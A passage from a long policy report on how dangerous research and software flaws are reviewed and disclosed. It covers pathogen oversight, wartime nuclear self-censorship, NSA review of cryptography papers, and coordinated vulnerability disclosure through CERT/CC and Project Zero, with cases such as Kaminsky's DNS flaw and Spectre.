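*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined the federal health department, which funds such work. It found that the department's reviews generally identify an experiment's risks and check the planned precautions, but that the department doesn't always share key information about these reviews with the public. In 2023 GAO had recommended that the department use standard terms to identify risky proposals and publish more about who reviews them, but by December 2025 it had done neither.

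Funders can be firm in private. The Intercept (2022) reported that NIH officials threatened to end a grant to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where Kawaoka worked, unless it changed its plan to have researchers exposed to modified bird flu quarantine at home. It also said NIH's oversight office had a reputation for timidity and for settling most problems through polite conversation.

Very few projects reach the highest level of review. Zimmer and Mueller reported that between 2017 and October 2022, the federal committee on potential pandemic pathogens considered only three studies that NIH wanted to fund.

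Journals also flag few papers. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes the *Journal of Virology*, began security screening after the anthrax letters of 2001. In the early years, its editors sent only a handful of many thousands of papers for further review. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals for a study published in 2011. Fewer than one in ten of the journals that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers, and a similar share had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years.

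When journals did ask the national board for advice, it was slow to recommend withholding anything. The first two papers it considered, in 2005, described efforts to revive the 1918 flu virus, and it advised publishing both in full. Paul Keim, who was acting chair during the bird flu dispute, later wished the board had had more time to consider the 1918 flu papers.

These low numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors don't recognise them. The FDA study suggests that reviewers overlook or excuse some borderline work. Either way, a journal is a poor place to catch dangerous work, because the result still exists after the paper is rejected, and the author can submit it elsewhere.

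### Researchers who asked first

Two groups sought advice much earlier. In 2013 Kevin Esvelt, then a biologist at Harvard University, realised that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could be used to build gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population even if the change doesn't help the organism survive. Esvelt and his colleagues talked to ecologists and to specialists in regulation and security before making the idea public. In July 2014 they published a description of the technology and a paper on how to regulate it, before any laboratory had reported such a drive in an animal.

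Esvelt and his colleagues chose to discuss gene drives openly, partly because a drive would spread slowly, over many generations, and scientists could detect it and design another to counter it. They also correctly expected others to arrive at the idea. In March 2015 Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier, in California, reported that they had independently developed a working drive in fruit flies. Later that year members of both groups joined other scientists in recommending laboratory safeguards. The early advice did not prevent every mistake. In 2017 Esvelt said he had been wrong to suggest using the simplest kind of drive against invasive species, because it might spread far beyond its target.

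The second group warned against mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria without compelling evidence of their safety. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and stopped. The group, which included Esvelt, Inglesby and Relman, had spent months consulting specialists in immunology, ecology and other fields before going public.

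Adamala and her colleagues had little to lose by stopping, because a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and nobody had a finished manuscript or a rival about to publish. Their public warning also drew attention to a possible weapon, a risk known as an attention hazard. They accepted that risk because many scientists would have to avoid the work, and those scientists first had to know about the danger.

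Both groups relied on personal contacts. Esvelt worked at a famous university, and several of the world's best-known biologists helped write the mirror-life paper. These cases show that early consultation is possible, but they are little evidence of whether an unknown researcher could have arranged it.

### Why the reviews failed

Late review explains more of these cases than any other cause. By the time the board saw the bird flu papers, the scientists had spent years on the work and the journals were waiting for an answer. Inglesby argued that a decision at the start would have been fairer to everyone involved. But early review could not have settled the mousepox case, because the result surprised the researchers who designed the experiment. The Boston team planned its study after its earlier grants had been approved. A researcher therefore needs somewhere to return when the work changes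 direction or produces something unexpected. The AI engineer needs this too, because her result also surprised her.

The failure of lists explains less. It accounts for horsepox, which was not among the 15 agents in the American policy, but not for bird flu, because an expert report had named the relevant kinds of experiment in 2004 and nobody had to act on it. In Boston the federal rules used a general definition instead of a list, and qualified people disagreed about what it covered. Similar disagreements have arisen over other coronaviruses. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* describes how NIH decided that one project by the research group EcoHealth Alliance fell outside its rules, although the project later produced viruses that were more virulent in mice with human-like receptors. The Pentagon's research agency rejected a similar proposal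 from the same group. Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who both sat on the bird flu board, concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the dual-use label had failed to identify the research that needs extra scrutiny.

In the best-known cases, researchers recognised at least some of the danger, although critics often say that the system depends too much on their doing so. Jackson and Ramshaw had mentioned a lethal virus in their proposal, Evans briefed an international committee, and Fouchier described his results in ominous terms. These cases may be a misleading sample, because an experiment whose danger nobody noticed is unlikely to become famous. Still, they suggest that training researchers to spot hazards would achieve little if the people they told looked only at containment.

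Bird flu is the clearest example of an institution that gained from approving the work, because the same agency commissioned the research and ran the board that judged the papers. The 2013 rules tried to reduce this conflict by moving the decision above the funding agency. The evidence from other cases is mixed. CSIRO and Boston University had an interest in their own projects, but an Australian government committee and a city health commission, which had less to gain, also approved the work. These two reviewers may have missed the wider question simply because their job was to check safety.

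### Were the fears justified?

Defenders of the research say several of these alarms were exaggerated. The Boston hybrid was less deadly to mice than the virus it came from. The altered bird flu viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets, a fact some board members had not understood in November 2011. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, worried that the reaction to the Boston study would make it harder to understand viruses that have killed millions of people.

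The benefits are also in dispute. The GAO found that research of this kind had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts did not broadly agree on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. No known attack has used any of these papers, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that publishing them was safe, since the information remains available and the tools for using it keep improving.

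Too much caution can also do harm. In 2013 scientists announced what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They published without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment seemed to exist. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested samples, their results contradicted the finding about antitoxins. A confidential test by a second laboratory before publication might have settled the question without alarming anyone.

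## What happens when a security agency reviews research?

Security agencies have usually got more from researchers by asking than by ordering. In 1940 American physicists ran their own scheme to keep their most dangerous uranium results out of print. In the 1980s cryptographers sent hundreds of papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, though no law required it. Orders to keep quiet sometimes had the opposite effect. But the NSA also had its own uses for what it read, so researchers couldn't be sure whose interests its advice served.

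### Szilard's failed pact

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, years before anyone knew that uranium could sustain one. Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he had in mind would not work. They also suspected him of wanting to profit from the patent.

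In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei could split. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

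On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he remembered proposing that nobody publish if fission turned out to release neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. But as Weart summarises the letter, Szilard wrote more tentatively that steps should perhaps be taken, and that a cable would follow if anyone agreed on them. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot on other business and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had given up, and published evidence that the neutrons existed.

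Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to accept a majority decision, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, to hold its papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promptly offered support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

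Joliot refused, for understandable reasons. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, and they needed discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. They doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. An American news release had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced their result. They also doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

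On April 22 Joliot's team in France published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, though Joliot had also received a vague letter and a late cable, and had no proof that his competitors had agreed to withhold their results.

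### Breit's committee

A year later the US government had a committee on uranium, but it wouldn't impose secrecy. An admiral who attended as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves, which some were already doing. In February 1940 Szilard had submitted a paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and carbon, and the American Institute of Physics (1940) confirmed by letter that it would hold the manuscript until he released it.

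In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also split. Turner suspected that the idea was too speculative to do harm, but he wanted someone else to judge. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard advised him to ask the journal for a delay, and Turner did. This was the simplest form of confidential consultation, and it worked because Turner knew whom to ask and Szilard had been thinking about the subject for years.

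Consultation couldn't help people who didn't know they had anything to ask about. On June 15, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's process without realizing it was connected to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a more systematic arrangement. He had proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April, while Weart places Breit's move around the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and, on his own initiative, wrote to the editors of scientific journals.

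Under Breit's plan, editors sent the committee any paper related to fission for prepublication review, in which an outside body examines a manuscript before it appears. Breit mailed each paper to his colleagues for comment. They released the harmless papers and withheld the rest, though a limited number of people in the field could still read those. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission without government help.

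Physicists accepted Breit's review procedure mainly because Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. It also helped that the reviewers were colleagues who understood the work, that authors kept credit for being first, and that anyone cut off from the journals could still learn what others were doing. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet built reputations. Breit also wrote to editors as chairman of an Academy committee, a position Szilard never held.

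One result withheld that spring may have affected the war. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it.

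However, the silence also revealed information. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, and had reported it in that journal in 1940. When he looked for foreign reactions in 1942, he found that the leading American physicists had stopped writing about fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, repeats the view that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. The missing papers were not the only clue, since Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research. Still, Breit's committee had protected the data but revealed that a bomb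 was worth pursuing, which was an idea hazard.

### Information that is secret from birth

Wartime censorship of the American press was also voluntary. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* explains that the government could prosecute a scientist who gave defence secrets to a newspaper, but that the Office of Censorship had no legal power over what periodicals printed.

Congress replaced this arrangement for nuclear research with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The two Acts created a category called restricted data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of their fuel, and the use of that fuel to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works at home and has never seen a government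 document.

The rule makes consultation difficult. A physicist outside the government who has a worrying idea about weapons can't safely ask a colleague whether it is dangerous, because the question may disclose restricted data. She can ask the Department of Energy, but she may then lose the right to discuss her own idea.

The government tried to enforce the rule against a publisher in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist who had never held a security clearance, had used published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. The magazine sent drafts to outside readers, and one draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who passed it to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the department Morland's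 sketches and asked whether they were accurate. Officials replied that the article contained restricted data, and when the editors refused to remove it, the government sued.

In March a federal judge forbade publication, reasoning that wrongly silencing a magazine was a smaller mistake than helping to bring about a nuclear war. But the lawsuit made the article famous, and other people went looking for the same information. One investigator found weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, described much of the design in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter on September 16. The government abandoned the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court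 ruled on whether information can be born secret.

Scientists inside the weapons laboratories have kept a great deal secret under the same Acts, so this case is poor evidence that compulsion never works. It does show that an order can do little to protect a secret that a determined amateur can reconstruct. The editors were also sued after asking an agency to check their facts, and other writers would remember that.

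### Secrecy orders on patents

Inventors face a more limited form of compulsion. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can require the Patent Office to keep an application secret, even if the inventor has never taken government money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, some orders only forbid export, while others ban all disclosure. An order lasts a year, but the U.S. Code lets the agency renew it repeatedly. The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and an inventor can seek compensation, though it may be small. One couple who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015.

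The latest count is 6,543 secrecy orders in effect, according to *Your patent sucks*, a video on the system. It adds that only 18 orders in fiscal 2025 were of the kind imposed on private inventors without government ties. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which compiles Patent Office figures, shows 5,915 orders in effect in 2020. It also lists 674 new orders over the five years to 2024, of which the NSA requested two.

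The AI engineer could avoid the review by never applying for a patent. If she did apply, several defence agencies would receive her method, and she might receive a secrecy order, but she would get no advice on whether to continue her research.

### The cryptographers and the NSA

In the 1970s researchers at Stanford and MIT developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. Until then governments had dominated cryptography. Martin Hellman, one of the Stanford researchers, asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, but they wouldn't tell him.

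*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a dispute that began in 1977, when the IEEE, an engineering society, scheduled a symposium with several important papers on new cryptographic methods. A member, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the society warning that the talks might break the law on arms exports, which treated some cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said it had not tried to suppress the research, and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the professors' universities would support them if there was trouble. The government took no action. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce,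 1984) reports that an internal Justice Department memo later found this use of the export rules unconstitutional, though the memo was not binding.

In October 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied through a university foundation for a patent on an encryption device. Six months later he received a secrecy order. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he explained the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The order included no reason, end date or indication of whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler also received a secrecy order. The press covered both cases, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. Officials blamed Davida's order on a "bureaucratic snafu," according to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department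 of Defense* (1988).

The NSA also sought influence over research funding. In 1975 it claimed that only it could fund cryptography research. Lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that paid for much of this work, found no basis for the claim, but the NSF later agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals. In 1980 Inman objected to two, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who with Adi Shamir had invented the RSA cipher. He suggested that they apply to the NSA for funding instead. The NSF funded both but asked Adleman to report any result that might need to be classified and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

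### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman told academics that open publication was harming the NSA's work, and that he might ask Congress for new powers if he and they couldn't agree. In response, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members were mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They first considered compulsory review and rejected it. None of them had sought a security clearance, so they couldn't assess how much secrecy the NSA needed, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

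The scheme they proposed in 1981 worked as follows:

1. The NSA, after consulting the relevant professional societies, named the topics it wanted to see.
2. An author who chose to take part sent the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returned it promptly with any request for changes, deletions or a delay, and explained the reasons as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
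5. The author and the journal could ignore the result.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. According to Landau, he also thought the larger danger to the country was that businesses had too little protection from electronic spying, which open research would help fix. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, published a report the same year that made a similar point about weak civilian systems.

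Wallerstein counts about 46 papers reviewed by 1982 and Landau 35, but both say the NSA found problems in only two. Wallerstein adds that the parties settled both to everyone's satisfaction. By 1988 the total had passed 500, and the NSA said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had decided not to publish after a request from the agency.

A researcher who sent a paper to the NSA usually got it back unchanged. Dangerous papers may have been rare, or people who had one may have kept it to themselves or published without asking. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would be published without review and do serious damage, and it disliked seeing a manuscript only when the journal did. Its answers were also of limited use, since explaining why a result was dangerous might reveal which codes the agency could break.

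The scheme improved relations between researchers and the NSA, as Shamir found in 1987. He and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute had invented a way to prove your identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They had already lectured on it in three parts of the world when the US Army reviewed their patent application and obtained a secrecy order. Shamir had to warn Americans who knew of the work that they could go to prison for disclosing it, and he told a conference committee that it should destroy its copies of his paper. Computer scientists phoned people they knew at the NSA, a *New York Times* reporter also called, and the order was lifted within two days. The NSA never confirmed that it had helped, but Shamir publicly thanked its staff for working behind the scenes.

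Pierce called the scheme a failure in 1984, which looks premature given how many papers arrived afterwards. It faded later, as cryptography became an international subject with commercial money behind it and the internet let authors bypass both the NSA and the journals. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox to hold back a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. A reader with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online, and the government didn't prosecute him. A few years later Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. Officials said yes, and he sued. The courts that ruled in his favour held that the code was protected speech. The government relaxed the export rules in 2000, and by then few researchers had much reason to send the NSA a draft.

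### An adviser that also attacks

The NSA protects American communications and reads foreign ones. Wallerstein's list of its reasons for reviewing papers shows how these jobs conflict. One reason was defensive, that a paper might expose a weakness in American codes. Two others were that a paper might give foreign governments codes the NSA couldn't break, or alert them to flaws in the codes they already used. In those two cases, the NSA could lose some of its ability to read foreign communications even if the paper made most people safer.

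The NSA's advice could therefore be both good and self-interested. In the 1970s, IBM consulted the agency while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. IBM's team had discovered a powerful new method of attack and strengthened the cipher against it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret, and academics published it only around 1990. The NSA also pressed IBM for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. In written answers printed in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the NSA denied weakening the standard and cited a Senate investigation that had cleared it of tampering with the design. It also acknowledged that strong cryptography abroad affects national security.

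*NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) argues that from the mid-1990s the NSA moved from delaying civilian cryptography to helping secure it. Trust in the agency fell again after 2013, when leaked documents suggested that it had planted a weakness in a random-number generator it had promoted as a standard.

Software flaws raise the same conflict. If an agency tells a software maker about a flaw, everyone can install a fix, but the agency can no longer use the flaw for spying. The US government decides such cases through its vulnerabilities equities process. The White House published the previously classified rules in 2017, as Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process* reported. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the maker submits it to a board of intelligence, military, law enforcement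 and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is to American intelligence. If the members can't agree, they vote. Each year they reconsider the flaws they have kept secret. The National Security Council oversees the process, but the NSA runs its secretariat.

The U.S. government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. It had kept ten of them secret after earlier reviews, according to *U.S. Government Reveals Record of 39 Zero-Day Vulnerability Disclosures*. The government didn't say how many flaws it was still keeping secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the review board usually favours defence.

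EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, shows the harm a wrong decision can do. It exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and the agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. When the NSA learned that someone had stolen the tool, it warned the company, which issued a repair in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The NotPetya attack used it in June and caused damage that the White House later estimated at $10 billion. The NSA's late warning helped those who had installed the repair, but many had not, and an earlier warning would have given them years to do so.

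The NSA sometimes discloses the flaws it finds. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and publicly took credit. But it is still responsible for both gathering intelligence and protecting systems, and its role in AI is growing. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes an executive order of June 2026 that gives the NSA's director a part in setting up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The agency also reportedly asked two AI companies that year to pause their research on cryptography. A developer who takes a flaw to the NSA may get the most expert opinion available, but she should ask first whether the agency can promise to tell the people who could fix the flaw.

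### What asking achieved that orders did not

Voluntary review began while papers were still in draft. Turner asked about plutonium before anyone else had read his paper, whereas the secrecy order on Shamir's invention arrived after a summer of public lectures. Voluntary review also let researchers correct the reviewers, who could be badly informed. According to the Defense Department, the Army hadn't known that Shamir's team was foreign or that the work was already public. And because researchers could refuse a request, they had less reason to hide their work.

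Breit's success depended heavily on the war. Many of the same physicists had discussed the same reaction in 1939 and failed to agree, and Fermi still thought secrecy absurd in early 1940. The main change over the following months was the news from Europe. It also helped that almost every important American physics paper passed through one journal's office, so a few letters to editors could close the main route to publication.

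The NSA's scheme had no war to encourage cooperation, though Inman's talk of legislation always put some pressure on researchers. It relied on the field being small. Wallerstein noted that cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of them working colleagues, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. A single agency understood the subject, and problem papers were rare. He warned that other sciences didn't share these conditions.

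Reviewing manuscripts before publication would miss much AI research, because researchers can post papers online without asking an editor and companies keep many of their most valuable methods unpublished. An AI engineer who fears her research is dangerous is in a position closer to Joliot's than to Breit's. She has competitors who may publish first, an employer that needs results, and no way to check whether anyone else has agreed to wait.

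## How do coordination bodies handle secret software flaws?

Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in software can take it to a coordinator, which checks the report, tells the makers in confidence, and publishes the flaw after a set time. The finder usually knows the publication date from the start, unlike the physicists who sent their papers to Breit in 1940. The arrangement suits a single flaw that a known company can repair, but it has worked poorly for the thousands of flaws that AI models found in 2026.

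### The worm that led to CERT/CC

On November 2, 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and it infected about 6,000 machines. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the experts at Berkeley and MIT who were trying to stop it, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Scherlis then proposed a permanent team to DARPA, the US defence research agency.

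DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team on December 13, with a coordination centre (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the host institute's magazine, site managers in an emergency often found it harder to communicate with one another than to deal with the technical problem.

In its early years, CERT/CC usually published nothing until the software's maker had a fix, and some makers were slow to produce one. In 1993, frustrated researchers began posting full details of flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq. CERT/CC (2000) used the same list to announce that it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix existed.

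### A case from report to publication

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describe roughly this procedure:

1. The finder fills in a form. CERT/CC gives her name to the makers unless she asks it not to.
2. CERT/CC tries to verify the flaw and decides whether to help. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy.
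3. It works out which makers' products contain the flaw and contacts them. This can be the hardest step, since many companies may have copied the same piece of code.
4. An embargo begins, meaning an agreed period during which those told of the flaw keep it secret. CERT/CC may also tell outside experts, its sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk.
5. The makers write and test their fixes.
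6. After 45 days, or on another date the parties have negotiated, CERT/CC publishes a note that credits the finder. The flaw also gets a numbered public record, called a CVE, so that customers can check whether they have installed the fix.

CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a cycle in which people who know of a flaw keep asking what to do about it and whom else to inform, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to inform. An AI engineer worried about dangerous research has almost the same questions. A coordinator can answer them and also help reach the software makers, because it knows whom to call at each one and they recognise its name.

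A finder who would rather the US government didn't know has good reason to read the list in step 4 carefully, since the government is CERT/CC's main sponsor. She can also report directly to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA used CERT/CC's case-handling platform from 2020 until September 17, 2026, when it switched to its own (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

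### How a deadline gives the finder leverage

Without a deadline, a software maker that stalls loses nothing as long as the person who found the flaw stays quiet. The finder can threaten to publish, but that looks like blackmail and may bring a lawsuit. Under a standing rule, the finder doesn't need to make a threat, because every maker has the same amount of time before publication, counted from the first email. The maker knows that its customers will soon ask why there is no fix.

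Google's Project Zero, which has looked for flaws in widely used software since 2014, is the strictest well-known example. From 2021 until November 2026, it gave software makers 90 days to release a fix and published the details 30 days after the fix came out. If there was no fix by day 90, it normally published anyway.

Google's team enforced its deadline for publishing flaws. In October 2014 it told Microsoft about a flaw in Windows 8.1. Microsoft planned to release its fix on January 13, 2015, two days after the deadline, and asked Google to wait. Google published the flaw on January 11. Microsoft complained that customers would suffer for the sake of a principle, and Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers whose fixes were nearly ready.

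SoftwareReviews reports that software makers could take six months to fix a flaw when Google's Project Zero began, and that they later fixed 97.7% of the flaws the team found within 90 days. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, and the figure covers only flaws found by a Google team. A lone researcher has less influence over software makers, which is one reason to go through CERT/CC.

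CERT/CC argues for publishing flaws even when there is no fix, because they don't stay secret. In its experience, people who find a flaw and see no responsible way to disclose it often feel they have to make it public to force the maker to act.

### Kaminsky's flaw in the naming system

Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to send people to false websites without touching their computers. The internet's naming system turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A server that doesn't have an address queries another server, attaches a random number between 0 and 65,535 to the query, and accepts the first answer with the same number. An attacker who guessed the number wrong usually had to wait, perhaps for a day, because the server stored the genuine answer and didn't query again. Kaminsky avoided this wait by requesting names that didn't exist, such as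 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. Each name gave him another guess, so within seconds he could make the one correct guess needed to take over all of example.com.

Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, who had written much of the most common naming software, and on March 31 sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to choose a fix. Servers would send each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel on the machine, so that an attacker would have to guess two numbers at once. This raised the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to as many as 4 billion. The fix also gave little hint of what Kaminsky had discovered, because Daniel Bernstein had long used random ports in his own naming software.

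On July 8, Microsoft, Cisco and many other makers released their fixes together. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate until he explained the flaw at a conference on August 6.

The secret lasted another 13 days. Some researchers suspected that Kaminsky was promoting an old problem, so he explained the flaw privately to two critics, who then vouched for him. On July 21 the researcher Thomas Dullien publicly guessed most of how the attack worked. One critic's company had prepared an explanation and posted it by mistake. The company removed it quickly, but copies had spread, and attack code appeared within days. On a test page that Kaminsky ran, 86% of visitors were using vulnerable servers in the first days after July 8, and 52% still were about two weeks later. The embargo had therefore held long enough for software makers to write the fix, but not for everyone to install it.

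### Spectre and Meltdown

On June 1, 2017, Jann Horn of Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. It discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces remain in its fast memory, and a hostile program can use them to work out passwords and other secrets. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, affected most computers and phones. Other teams discovered them independently that year.

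Fixing the Meltdown and Spectre flaws required changes to operating systems as well as chips, so Google's Project Zero made a rare exception to its 90-day disclosure rule, and the companies agreed to disclose the flaws on January 9, 2018. Microsoft, Amazon and other large firms joined the work. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had also told Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before the US government knew. Many smaller cloud companies weren't told, nor was CERT/CC. No full count of the people involved is public. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed the government because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws.

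The secret got out through Linux, whose programmers work in public. They were rushing through a large change to how the system separates its own memory from that of other programs, and outsiders wondered why. On December 26 an AMD engineer posted that AMD's chips didn't need the change, and described the kind of attack they resisted. The Register reported the Intel flaw on January 2. The companies went public the next day, six days early and 216 days after Horn's first report.

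CERT/CC learned of the flaws at the same time as everyone else. Its first published advice was to replace the processor, which almost nobody could do, and it soon changed this to installing updates. Leaving CERT/CC out removed one possible source of leaks, but gave it no time to prepare advice for the people who turned to it.

### SharePoint

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher, Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin for breaking into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside organisations. The contest's organisers passed the details to Microsoft, which released fixes on July 8. But attackers had begun using the flaws the day before, and they also found a way around the first fixes. The attacks affected about 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons.

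Some suspected a leak from Microsoft's partner programme, which gives roughly 100 security companies early details of flaws so that they can prepare protection for their customers. Dustin Childs, who works for the contest's organisers, said that partners had received information on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and thought that a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation. Microsoft investigated. It blamed the attacks on groups in China, where companies can be legally required to report flaws to the government. In August it stopped sending sample attack code to some Chinese partners.

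The timing suggests a leak, but the public evidence is circumstantial. Somebody could have found the flaws independently, particularly after the contest showed that SharePoint was worth attacking. If a partner did leak, the case illustrates how the risk grows with the number of people consulted. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

### Missing makers and angry ones

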